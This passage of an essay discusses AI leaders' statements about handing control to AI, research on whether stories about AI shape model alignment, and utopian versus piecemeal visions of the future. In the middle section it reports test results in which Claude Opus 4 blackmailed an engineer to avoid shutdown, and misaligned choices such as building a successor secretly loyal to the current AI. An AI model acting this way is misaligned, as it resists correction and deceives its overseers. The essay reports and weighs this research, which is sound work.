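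His distinction accounts for most of the quotations, since a self-driving car makes life-critical decisions and nobody thinks it governs anyone. It doesn't account for the passage about resources, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. Amodei had offered that arrangement as one possibility among others, and said the AI's judgement could derive from human values. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is still reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

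Amodei and Altman have stated similar positions on handing control to AI. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month. His emphasis had changed since "The Gentle Singularity", where he described a takeoff that had already started and said little about who would be in charge.

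The vision had become a liability for Anthropic. The idea that AI would soon make better decisions than people had helped make the technology attractive, but critics now quoted it as a threat. Mills reported that some AI leaders privately feared such talk would feed a public backlash. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said that week that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Anthropic had also just gone public, and its shares fell below their first-day price on the day of the dispute, though they had already been volatile.

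The sale of shares shows van Lente's process at work more clearly than the argument about free will does. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its filing that each version of Claude "directly accelerates development of the next". Amodei now says that society may want limits on AI building its own successors, but he doesn't say what those limits should be. The two statements can both be true, but shareholders bought a company that promised acceleration, so a limit that slowed development would harm Anthropic more than it would have before the sale.

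Five days after the Axios report, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also said it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the companies know that a handover is unpopular but have no better plan. He knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligence at all. None of the companies has offered to do that, so on his view they have changed how they describe the future without adding another option.

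## Do stories about AI shape how AI systems behave?

Visions of AI usually shape the future by influencing people, who then vote, invest or sign petitions. But developers also train language models on enormous quantities of text, including novels about murderous robots, essays like Amodei's and long arguments about how AI might kill everyone. If a model learns from that text how an AI behaves, a widely told story about AI could help bring about what it describes even if it persuades no one.

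### How a story could come true

Developers usually train a language model in three stages:

1. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across hundreds of billions of words or more, mostly from the web.
2. In midtraining, near the end of that process, developers switch to a smaller amount of text that they have chosen more carefully.
3. In post-training, the model learns to act as a helpful assistant, by copying good answers and by earning rewards (reinforcement learning).

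A pretrained model can continue almost any text. If the text begins with an AI learning that its engineers will shut it down tonight, the model may continue it with the AI fighting back, as happens in many of the stories it was trained on. Post-training replaces this prediction with the behaviour the developer wants, but mainly in situations like the ones it covers. In other situations, the model may still act like the AI in those stories. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the developer's intentions, for example by deceiving people or resisting control.

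Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had written an influential essay on the idea that stories about AI shape how AI systems behave, still called it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thought pretraining had a minor influence on a model's alignment and post-training mattered much more. It pointed out that Anthropic's Claude 4 mostly didn't act like a science-fiction villain.

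### The main test

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training small models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and learned from about 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Only the text about AI differed:

- One model learned from ordinary web text.
- For another, a program removed text that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human characters badly. This was about 9% of the total, and the team filled the gap by repeating other text.
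- Another learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents in which an AI behaves badly.
- The last learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents in which an AI behaves well.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. In one sample question, from *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the current AI's goals. The team used other AI models to write the invented documents, which included news articles, research papers and film summaries. The documents matched 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook.

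The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer. For the last column, the team told the models that they were AI assistants.

| Text about AI | Matched questions | Textbook questions | Matched questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 41% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 12% |

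Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Most of the effect remained after post-training, and it also carried over to the textbook questions. Tice and colleagues suggest that the good examples helped because the AI in them often considers the wrong choice and explains why it rejects it, whereas a model that has never encountered such a situation has no example to follow.

The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. The model trained on ordinary text and the one that saw extra misbehaviour both chose the misaligned answer at close to the 50% rate expected from guessing. After post-training, the model that saw extra misbehaviour did better than the other. Perhaps developers can more easily train away a behaviour that the model already recognises. But when the team added the same kind of documents only near the end of training, the models chose the misaligned answer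 67% to 74% of the time before post-training and about 47% afterwards. Frightening text can therefore do harm, at least when a model sees a lot of it late in training.

These models are far smaller than the ones people use, and the team trained only one of each kind. A model's multiple-choice answer is also roughly like a person's stated intention, which is the weakest grade of evidence. The good examples did not protect models from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave worse in general.

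The team has also withdrawn a claim from an earlier online version, that more training on unrelated material, such as Python exercises, moved models back towards what they had learned before post-training. The pattern disappeared when the team repeated the test with about a hundred times as much data, and the team wrote that it had been "mostly reading tea leaves".

### Larger models

Anthropic took up this question after seeing Claude use blackmail in tests. In one scenario, an AI learns from company emails that a man is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. This weakens the AI Futures Project's argument from Claude 4's good behaviour.

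In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the misbehavior to a gap in Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations in which the model didn't use tools or act on its own. They think that when it had to act in a dramatic situation, it treated the prompt as the start of a story and behaved as AIs in stories do. In a similar test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

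Researchers had a model write about 12,000 stories in which an AI acted in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. The narrator explained why the AI acted as it did and how it handled criticism or set boundaries. None of the stories was written to target blackmail, and many described ordinary awkward conversations. Adding them to other documents about the constitution cut blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. With a large set of documents and stories together, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

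Training examples seem to work better when they show the AI's reasons. When Anthropic trained a model on thousands of examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar traps, misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values, it fell to 3%. Kutasov and colleagues remain unsure what a story needs, and say that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in this test, but Anthropic also changed much else in its training, so the improvement can't be credited to the stories alone.

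OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a less encouraging result. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on Tice's documents about well-behaved AIs and another on those about badly behaved ones. A third copy was trained on neither. To isolate the effect of the documents, they then gave all three copies the usual reasoning training but no safety training.

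On Tice's multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, although the gaps were smaller. In conversations, the two kinds of document mostly had similar effects, and both copies did at least as well as the one that had seen neither. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad examples did better than the copy trained on good ones. When carrying out tasks, the three models were about equally aligned on average. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may simply make alignment more prominent. The effect was weaker on what the models did than on their multiple-choice answers, much as it was weaker on whether people signed a petition on AI than on whether they said they would.

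In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) taught models of up to 110 billion parameters to choose crews for trading ships. Some models first read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, while others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which both approaches gave the same answer. When the approaches later conflicted, models that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and models that had read about profit chose profit 92% of the time. The training examples favoured neither approach, so the difference came from the early reading. The researchers also found that later training can easily undo this effect.

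The team then replaced 164 (2%) of the practice examples with ones that favoured profit. The charter models now followed the charter only 13% of the time, though they could still recite it and said they preferred following rules to making money. In a related test with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose profit.

The experiments are fairly consistent with the idea that text about good behaviour mainly strengthens later training that encourages the same behaviour. Anthropic followed its documents with safety training, and the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning. OpenAI left safety training out, and Baines's team added examples that encouraged the opposite behaviour. Stories therefore seem to help when added to safety training, but they look like a poor substitute for it.

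### Fiction written for models

Anthropic was not the first to write fiction for this purpose. Scott Siskind, who blogs as Scott Alexander, helped write the AI Futures Project's sceptical post, which ended with a joke that if the theory were true, a few thousand books about well-behaved AI would solve alignment. According to *Here's an Idea for You* (2025), he later gave Aaron Silverbook a $5,000 grant to produce about five thousand such novels.

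Silverbook used AI to retell out-of-copyright books. His progress report, *Silicon Morality Plays*, gives the example of *Huckleberry Finn* with a helpful AI companion "who doesn't turn evil in the third act". He then tried to avoid AI's bad reputation altogether. *Special Persona Training* describes training a model on half a billion tokens of stories about angelic creatures, then telling it that it is one of them.

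Tice and colleagues tested both collections. The angelic stories did better than ordinary text when the team told the model it was one of the creatures, but both collections did much worse than the documents about specific hard choices. Those documents closely resembled the test questions, which may explain much of their advantage. Long fiction is also mostly plot and scenery. Silverbook's novels average about 170,000 tokens, while Anthropic's more successful stories average about 2,500 and concentrate on how the AI thinks and acts.

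The kind of character who does the good deed may also matter. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports experiments that trained existing models, such as GPT-4.1, on thousands of short stories about people. In some stories, a helpful person gives subtly harmful advice after being insulted. When only 100 of the 6,000 stories followed this pattern, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude, and in none where the user stayed polite.

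The models picked up habits mainly from characters who resembled them. In one test, helpful characters talked about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. The trained assistant tended to talk about bees. If this holds for ordinary fiction, the Terminator may be fairly harmless because it is nothing like a polite assistant. HAL 9000, the courteous computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, could be a worse influence.

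### Good behaviour and good futures

All of these experiments concern characters who make choices, whereas a positive vision usually describes the world that results. Altman's "The Gentle Singularity", for example, has no scene in which an AI must decide whether to accept being shut down. A model trained on thousands of such essays might learn that AI makes people rich without learning what to do when its task conflicts with its instructions. The *Huckleberry Finn* retellings come closest to testing this, because their AI is kind but seldom faces a high-stakes choice.

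A story about a pleasant future could teach a model the wrong lesson. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* describes an entry to the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest in which a central AI manages the fair distribution of goods. People may like that world, but a model could learn from it that an AI should be in charge, which Altman and Amodei now say they oppose. Conversely, a story about a dictator whose AI refuses to help him round up his opponents might be good training material, though few people would call it a positive vision.

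Stories about the most powerful systems may need the most attention. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, worries the problem could get far worse once models begin to think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because their training text seems to portray such AIs much more negatively. Writers who want to help could describe a superintelligence that has the chance to take control but declines, and give its reasons.

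No published experiment seems to have separated the effects of the two kinds of story. A developer could train one model with added essays about abundance and another with an equal amount of added fiction about AIs under pressure, then run the blackmail test on both.

### Do the frightening stories have to go?

If dark stories make AI systems worse, people might ask novelists and safety researchers to stop writing them. That could do a lot of harm, because people can't prepare for a danger that nobody is willing to describe. The ozone treaty, for example, followed a public warning.

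But developers can choose what a model learns from without changing what people read. Tice's team removed nearly all discussion of AI from a model's training data, though this turned out to be mostly unnecessary. After post-training, a model trained on unfiltered text plus good examples chose the misaligned answer 12% of the time, compared with 11% for a model trained on the same examples with the other AI text removed.

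Removing too much material about AI can also do harm. The model that had learned almost nothing about AI scored worse than the ordinary one on tests of traits such as psychopathy, probably because it had little information about how an AI should behave. Tice and colleagues think removal still makes sense for some material, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model detect when someone is watching.

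Stories can also affect how AI systems behave through users' expectations, which choosing the training text doesn't address. Scientific American cites an MIT Media Lab study in which people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile exchange, and the chatbot then behaved as they expected. Users get those expectations from films and news, which developers don't control.

Ed Finn (2026) worries in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* about the thousands of scary stories that models have already learned from. But developers have much more influence than novelists, because they can add text late in training, whatever the rest of the internet contains. In Tice's experiment, half a billion tokens of good examples in the last 1% of training cut misaligned answers from 45% to 1% before post-training, and to about 14% after it.

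This also moves debate about visions of AI's future out of public view. Anyone can read Altman's essay and object to it, as Mowshowitz did, but few people outside a company will ever read the stories it writes for its models or know whose idea of good behaviour those stories teach. Baines and colleagues had to base their methods on what companies have made public, and they warn that actual practice may differ.

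## How specific should a vision be?

AI models learned more from documents about specific hard choices than from long novels about kind machines. People, by contrast, may respond worse to more detail, at least when it describes a perfect society. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and writes about the long-term future, found it very hard to describe a utopia without putting people off.

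### Why utopias put people off

Karnofsky collected descriptions of ideal societies, mostly from fiction, and wrote some of his own. He then asked several hundred people online to rate the most appealing ones. As Karnofsky reports in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, none averaged as high as 4 out of 5. He thinks utopias tend to put people off in three ways:

- They sound dull. People get much of their satisfaction from overcoming difficulties, and friendships often grow out of shared trouble or jokes at somebody's expense. A perfect world seems to have little room for either.
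- They sound homogeneous. A writer who describes daily life has to pick a way of living, and most readers would not choose it. When everyone in the story lives that way, readers suspect that somebody is forcing them to.
- They sound alien. People value many things about their lives that they couldn't list, so an unfamiliar world always seems to lack something. Karnofsky thinks people from 1,000 years ago would have found a description of today's world horrible too.

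One of Karnofsky's examples is *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a planned community. Its members work four hours a day and spend the rest on music, chess or tennis. Karnofsky thinks nearly every sentence of a summary sounds like an improvement on life today, yet he pictures fake smiles and half-hearted tennis. More detail makes the community sound worse, since it raises its children together and treats personal thanks as taboo.

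Simple arithmetic may explain part of this. Suppose a utopia has seven unusual customs, and each appeals to nine in ten readers. If liking one custom is independent of liking the others, fewer than half of readers will like all seven.

In Karnofsky's survey, the highest-rated utopia was the least specific about how people live. Everyone could do as they liked as long as they didn't interfere with others, and technology had made everyone rich. This surprised him, because most respondents were on the political left, and a utopia he had written around government did very badly. He compares the winner to the "meta-utopia" of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, in which people move freely between communities with different ideals.

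But a world of free choice is hard to picture, so Karnofsky doubts that it can inspire anyone. A writer who describes a particular way of life instead can make it seem oppressive.

The survey is weak evidence for this dilemma. It was informal, Karnofsky chose the texts, and most people could still have liked a description that averaged just under 4. The green city in the experiments on imagined societies was fairly concrete, and its average rating works out at about 4 on a five-point scale, so some concrete visions are evidently quite popular.

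People rated single features much higher than whole societies. "No one goes hungry" and "there is no violent conflict" both scored at least 4.5. People seem to agree more readily on which evils to remove than on what life should be like afterward, which may be why company leaders' visions of AI so often include curing diseases.

### Karnofsky's way out

Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia* describes a range of utopias, from conservative to radical. The most conservative is today's world without cancer, which sounds neither dull nor alien but isn't very inspiring. Readers can improve it by removing other things they think are plainly bad, such as hunger or racism. In the most radical, everyone feels as much pleasure as possible all the time, which many people would call a dystopia.

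Karnofsky imagines a world where nobody has to work for food or medical care, and people compete to make extraordinary art and games. They still get jealous, fail at their ambitions and argue about taste. In a more radical version, meditation and similar practices have made nearly everyone calmer and less envious, and he admits that this already sounds a little duller.

Lastly, Karnofsky imagines a waiting room with a door to each of these four worlds. People choose a door and decide in advance how they will reconsider, for example by returning to the waiting room after ten years. Anyone can add another world. He finds this "somewhat plausible and satisfying", though he doesn't say that of any of the four worlds alone.

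His range shows readers that a better world need not be an all-or-nothing choice. It doesn't show that they would find the waiting room easier to picture than Nozick's communities, and he gives only his own verdict on it.

He thinks people will do better by improving the world slowly, through many separate decisions, than by building a utopia from a design. This is because changes that sound dreadful when everyone makes them at once can be fine when different people make different choices. For instance, casual sex is far more common than it was when Aldous Huxley wrote *Brave New World*, but nobody has abolished monogamy.

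### Popper and piecemeal reform

The philosopher Karl Popper had a more serious objection to detailed utopias, which is that people might try to build them. He wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) in New Zealand after fascism had reached his native Austria. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he called this work his "war effort". Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

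1. Anyone who wants to rebuild a whole society needs a blueprint of the finished result.
2. Rebuilding disrupts many people's lives for years, and they will object. The builders need enough power to overrule them, which leads towards dictatorship.
3. The work takes generations. The next ruler may prefer a different blueprint and tear down what the last one built.
4. People learn how societies work from experience, and nobody has enough experience of rebuilding a whole one to predict what will happen.
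5. So reformers should find the greatest and most urgent evils and fight those, one institution at a time.

Popper called the last step piecemeal social engineering. A government might introduce unemployment insurance, see whether it helps, and change it if it doesn't. A mistake in one reform does limited damage, and citizens who disagree about the perfect society can still agree that poverty is bad. Popper still saw room for hope, and at the start of *Utopia and Violence* he counts himself among the "hopeful enemies of violence".

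Alexander thinks the argument depends mostly on the fourth step, since every government has to inconvenience some people and eventually hand over power. The lack of experience Popper describes might only mean that nobody had tried hard enough, but the Soviet Union did try. Its planners based coffin production on predicted deaths, so if the plan called for 1,000 coffins and only 800 people died, workers still had to make all 1,000.

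A superintelligent planner might get the number of coffins right. That would weaken the fourth step, although the planner would still need to know what people want, and people often disagree about that. The second step would be more worrying, because a ruler with such a system would need fewer people's cooperation to overrule everyone else.

The futurist Kevin Kelly calls steady improvement without an end state "protopia". William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, treats it as essentially Popper's idea and compares it to climbing a hill by always stepping upwards, without first working out which hill is highest. Alexander uses a similar picture against Popper, arguing that a society that only steps upwards can get stuck on a small hill, because it would have to go down before climbing a higher one.

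Alexander therefore proposes a middle course, in which reformers tackle connected problems together without rebuilding everything. AI has such problems. For example, if one country makes its companies test their models more carefully, companies elsewhere may overtake them, so its government may need to negotiate an international agreement while it writes its own rules.

### Trial and error when change is fast

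Trial and error works best when a trial is small, its results arrive before the next big decision, and people can undo it. Unemployment insurance fits well because a parliament can try it in one region for two years and then repeal it.

Advanced AI may not suit trial and error. In a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, MacAskill said his colleagues' best guess was that once AI automates AI research, about five years of progress might happen in one. A regulator who spent that year testing a safety rule would finish with evidence about systems that were five years out of date at today's pace of progress. A parliament also could not undo a mistake that had let an AI system take control.

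MacAskill thinks learning would be possible. People once imagined AI going from below human level to far above it in days or weeks, but he now considers that much less likely. At a slower pace, developers could study the first human-level systems to learn how to align the next ones. His colleagues still gave a much larger leap a roughly 10% to 20% chance.

Rapid change makes piecemeal reform harder, but it makes blueprints even less reliable. Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of society, because it depends partly on discoveries that nobody can foresee. If AI speeds up discovery, a blueprint will go out of date sooner.

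A follower of Popper could conclude that governments should slow AI development until people can learn from mistakes again. For example, companies might have to release each system to a few users first and wait for the results before training a stronger one. This piecemeal argument for caution doesn't depend on a picture of an ideal society.

### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill instead proposes aiming for an intermediate state from which society is on track for a future nearly as good as possible, whatever that turns out to be. He calls this state viatopia, meaning "by way of this place". Similarly, a teenager with no career plan can still see that a good education will keep options open.

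He rejects utopianism because people in every generation have been confident about the perfect society, and their descendants have found their mistakes obvious. He expects our descendants to find ours obvious too. He objects to protopianism because superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and a person who simply solves the most urgent one has no way to choose among them.

To say what a waystation would contain, MacAskill borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who described "primary goods" as things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that some goods are similarly useful to any society:

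- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological ability
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

He also wants conditions that help a society choose well. People should keep many futures possible, reflect on their values, and debate in ways that let better arguments win. Their decisions should help them get what they value, and the arrangement should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. He calls the list provisional.

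In a footnote to the essay, Forethought defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome, meaning one better than 99.99% of the ways things could go from here. Suppose that outcome is worth 100 units and extinction is worth zero. A society with a 60% chance of a future worth 90 and a 40% chance of extinction has an expected value of 54. It would count as a viatopia, even though it lacks the "very low" risk of catastrophe on MacAskill's list. The definition therefore needs the list, or a separate limit on risk, to match what he seems to have in mind.

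Wiblin compares the idea to founding a country. People who can't agree on its laws may still agree to hold a convention with fair voting rules. MacAskill likes the comparison because the American convention of 1787 set procedures that let later generations change their minds.

### Cures or safety?

MacAskill's main example is whether to speed up AI to cure disease and end poverty sooner, or slow it down and invest in safety and wisdom. The table shows roughly how someone with each outlook would answer.

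| Outlook | First concern | Advice on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Utopian | One ideal society | Go at whatever pace makes that ideal most likely |
| Protopian | The worst problems people have now | Probably speed up, because AI could end obvious evils such as disease |
| Viatopian | Keeping a very good future within reach | Accept later cures if speed could lock in a very bad future |

The utopian's answer depends entirely on the ideal being right. MacAskill gives the example of someone who believes in maximising total happiness, builds an AI with that belief and hands control to it. If the belief is wrong, people may be unable to correct it.

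MacAskill is less fair to the protopian. Wiblin pointed out that if AI might kill everyone soon, that is a near-term problem too. MacAskill replied that such a risk is harder to assess, and that protopianism gives no grounds for saying that one problem matters much more than another. But ordinary arithmetic can provide those grounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going slower would delay cures by five years, causing five million more deaths a year, and cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. The delay would cause 25 million deaths, while the lower risk would save 400 million lives on average, counting only the eight billion people alive today. A protopian who did this sum would also slow down.

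The two outlooks lead to different choices when the danger doesn't kill anyone. Suppose instead that going faster carries no risk of extinction but a 5% chance that one company gains permanent control of the world, and that this company would cure everybody. Someone who looks only at present suffering would go faster. MacAskill would probably go slower, because people could no longer correct their moral mistakes. Popper, who spent the war writing against tyranny, would surely have agreed with him, so MacAskill's criticism applies better to a narrow kind of protopianism than to Popper.

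People who aim for viatopia can also disagree about when to slow AI down. MacAskill wants to slow it when it starts to automate AI research, but he opposes a halt to new training runs now. He thinks less careful companies would catch up during the halt, while everyone stockpiled chips that would make the later surge in AI progress faster. He would even like algorithms to improve sooner, so that AI starts improving itself while there are fewer chips to run it on. Someone who shared his goal but trusted governments to enforce a halt and control the chips could reasonably want one today.

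### Does viatopia add anything?

Readers of the essay objected that piecemeal reformers already work for most of the goods on MacAskill's list. One of them, Simon, asked for a case in which the two outlooks would lead to different actions. Wiblin asked whether the idea was "trivially obvious", since it means only that people should get to a place from which they can reach a good future. MacAskill conceded that it was "not the most substantive thing" and said he meant it as a framework for organising thought.

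MacAskill's best answer to Simon's question is a proposal that nobody settle other star systems before 2100. The first settlers might be impossible to overtake, so an early launch could decide who owns much of the universe. Nobody suffers from this problem now, so it would never top a list of urgent evils. MacAskill calls such a rule "lock-out", a firm decision now that keeps a bigger one open.

David Mathers, another reader, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. The comparison with a teenager is a partial reply, because a person can choose a school without choosing a career. But parents know that education helps because they have seen many children grow up, whereas nobody has seen a society live through superintelligence. Popper's point about experience applies to waystations too, though a mistake about a waystation should be easier to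 correct if its builders have kept their options open.

Simon suggested that governments could prevent any one company from dominating superintelligence, tax the harm that companies do to others, and let markets find the best future. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that a market can work perfectly while billions of people stay poor, so a good result might depend mostly on how governments redistribute wealth. Simon agreed that redistribution was important. Their exchange produced firmer advice than the essay had, because they were arguing about particular institutions.

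### Can a waystation motivate anyone?

Few people dream of reaching an intermediate state like viatopia. Karnofsky's dilemma seems to apply to it as much as to Nozick's communities, since neither idea describes daily life. Nobody seems to have tested whether reading about viatopia leads people to act. Viatopia is also hard to use in backcasting, which needs a definite goal.

In a forum reply to the idea, Charbel-Raphaël suggests combining the approaches. Communities would try out their own small utopias, governments would keep a "protopia budget" for the most pressing problems, and everyone would share the aim of viatopia. He thinks the shared aim is the hard part, because shared values usually come from history rather than design, but he cites the United Nations Charter as an exception.

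A vision could also be vague about how people live and specific about who makes the decisions. "No single company or government may control the most powerful AI" doesn't dictate how people spend their time, so it avoids sounding dull or homogeneous, and a legislator could start drafting a law from it. In the interview, MacAskill stressed similar questions about how widely to share power, who should have it, when to make the biggest decisions and by what method. These questions are easier to act on than a general wish for wisdom.

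### Whose goods?

People would also disagree about the supposedly universal goods. Material abundance is an odd requirement for anyone who would rather live simply, as the people in the experimenters' green city do. Hans Jonas would have questioned whether more technological ability is always an advantage. MacAskill says that some religious believers might refuse to reflect on their values for fear of losing their faith, so a society that encourages reflection is not neutral.

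MacAskill wants better arguments to win, but the writer Wei Dai points out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Dai thinks most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that AI may make this worse. He believes a solution would need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one convincing enough for everyone to accept. If he is right, viatopia would postpone the disagreement about the good life but start a new one about how to think.

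MacAskill hopes people don't need to agree. He prefers compromise, in which groups trade so that each gets most of what it values. For example, people who care about the Earth could look after it while others build new societies around distant stars. He admits that trade would do much less for groups that all want as many resources as possible. His biggest worry is blackmail, where someone threatens to do something terrible unless others meet their demands.

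Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, sees viatopia as building on Nozick's libertarian ideal, and describes how a world of many communities could fail. If borders are too open, one culture could use AI-made propaganda to absorb all the others. If communities close their borders to protect themselves, their members may be unable to leave. Somebody has to decide how open the borders should be, and a libertarian and a religious traditionalist would probably choose differently.

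Mathers also noticed that the essay's list didn't mention the concentration of power or wealth. MacAskill addressed power at length in the interview a month later. He wants it spread widely, because any single ruler would probably have mistaken values, and the people who seize total power tend to be worse than average. He acknowledges that many people who worry about extinction want it concentrated.

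The American convention had the same difficulty. Its delegates were all men, and many owned slaves. They agreed on procedures that let later generations change a great deal, but they also barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and prohibited amending that clause until then. MacAskill leaves open whether AI systems and future generations should have a say in the decisions he wants to postpone.
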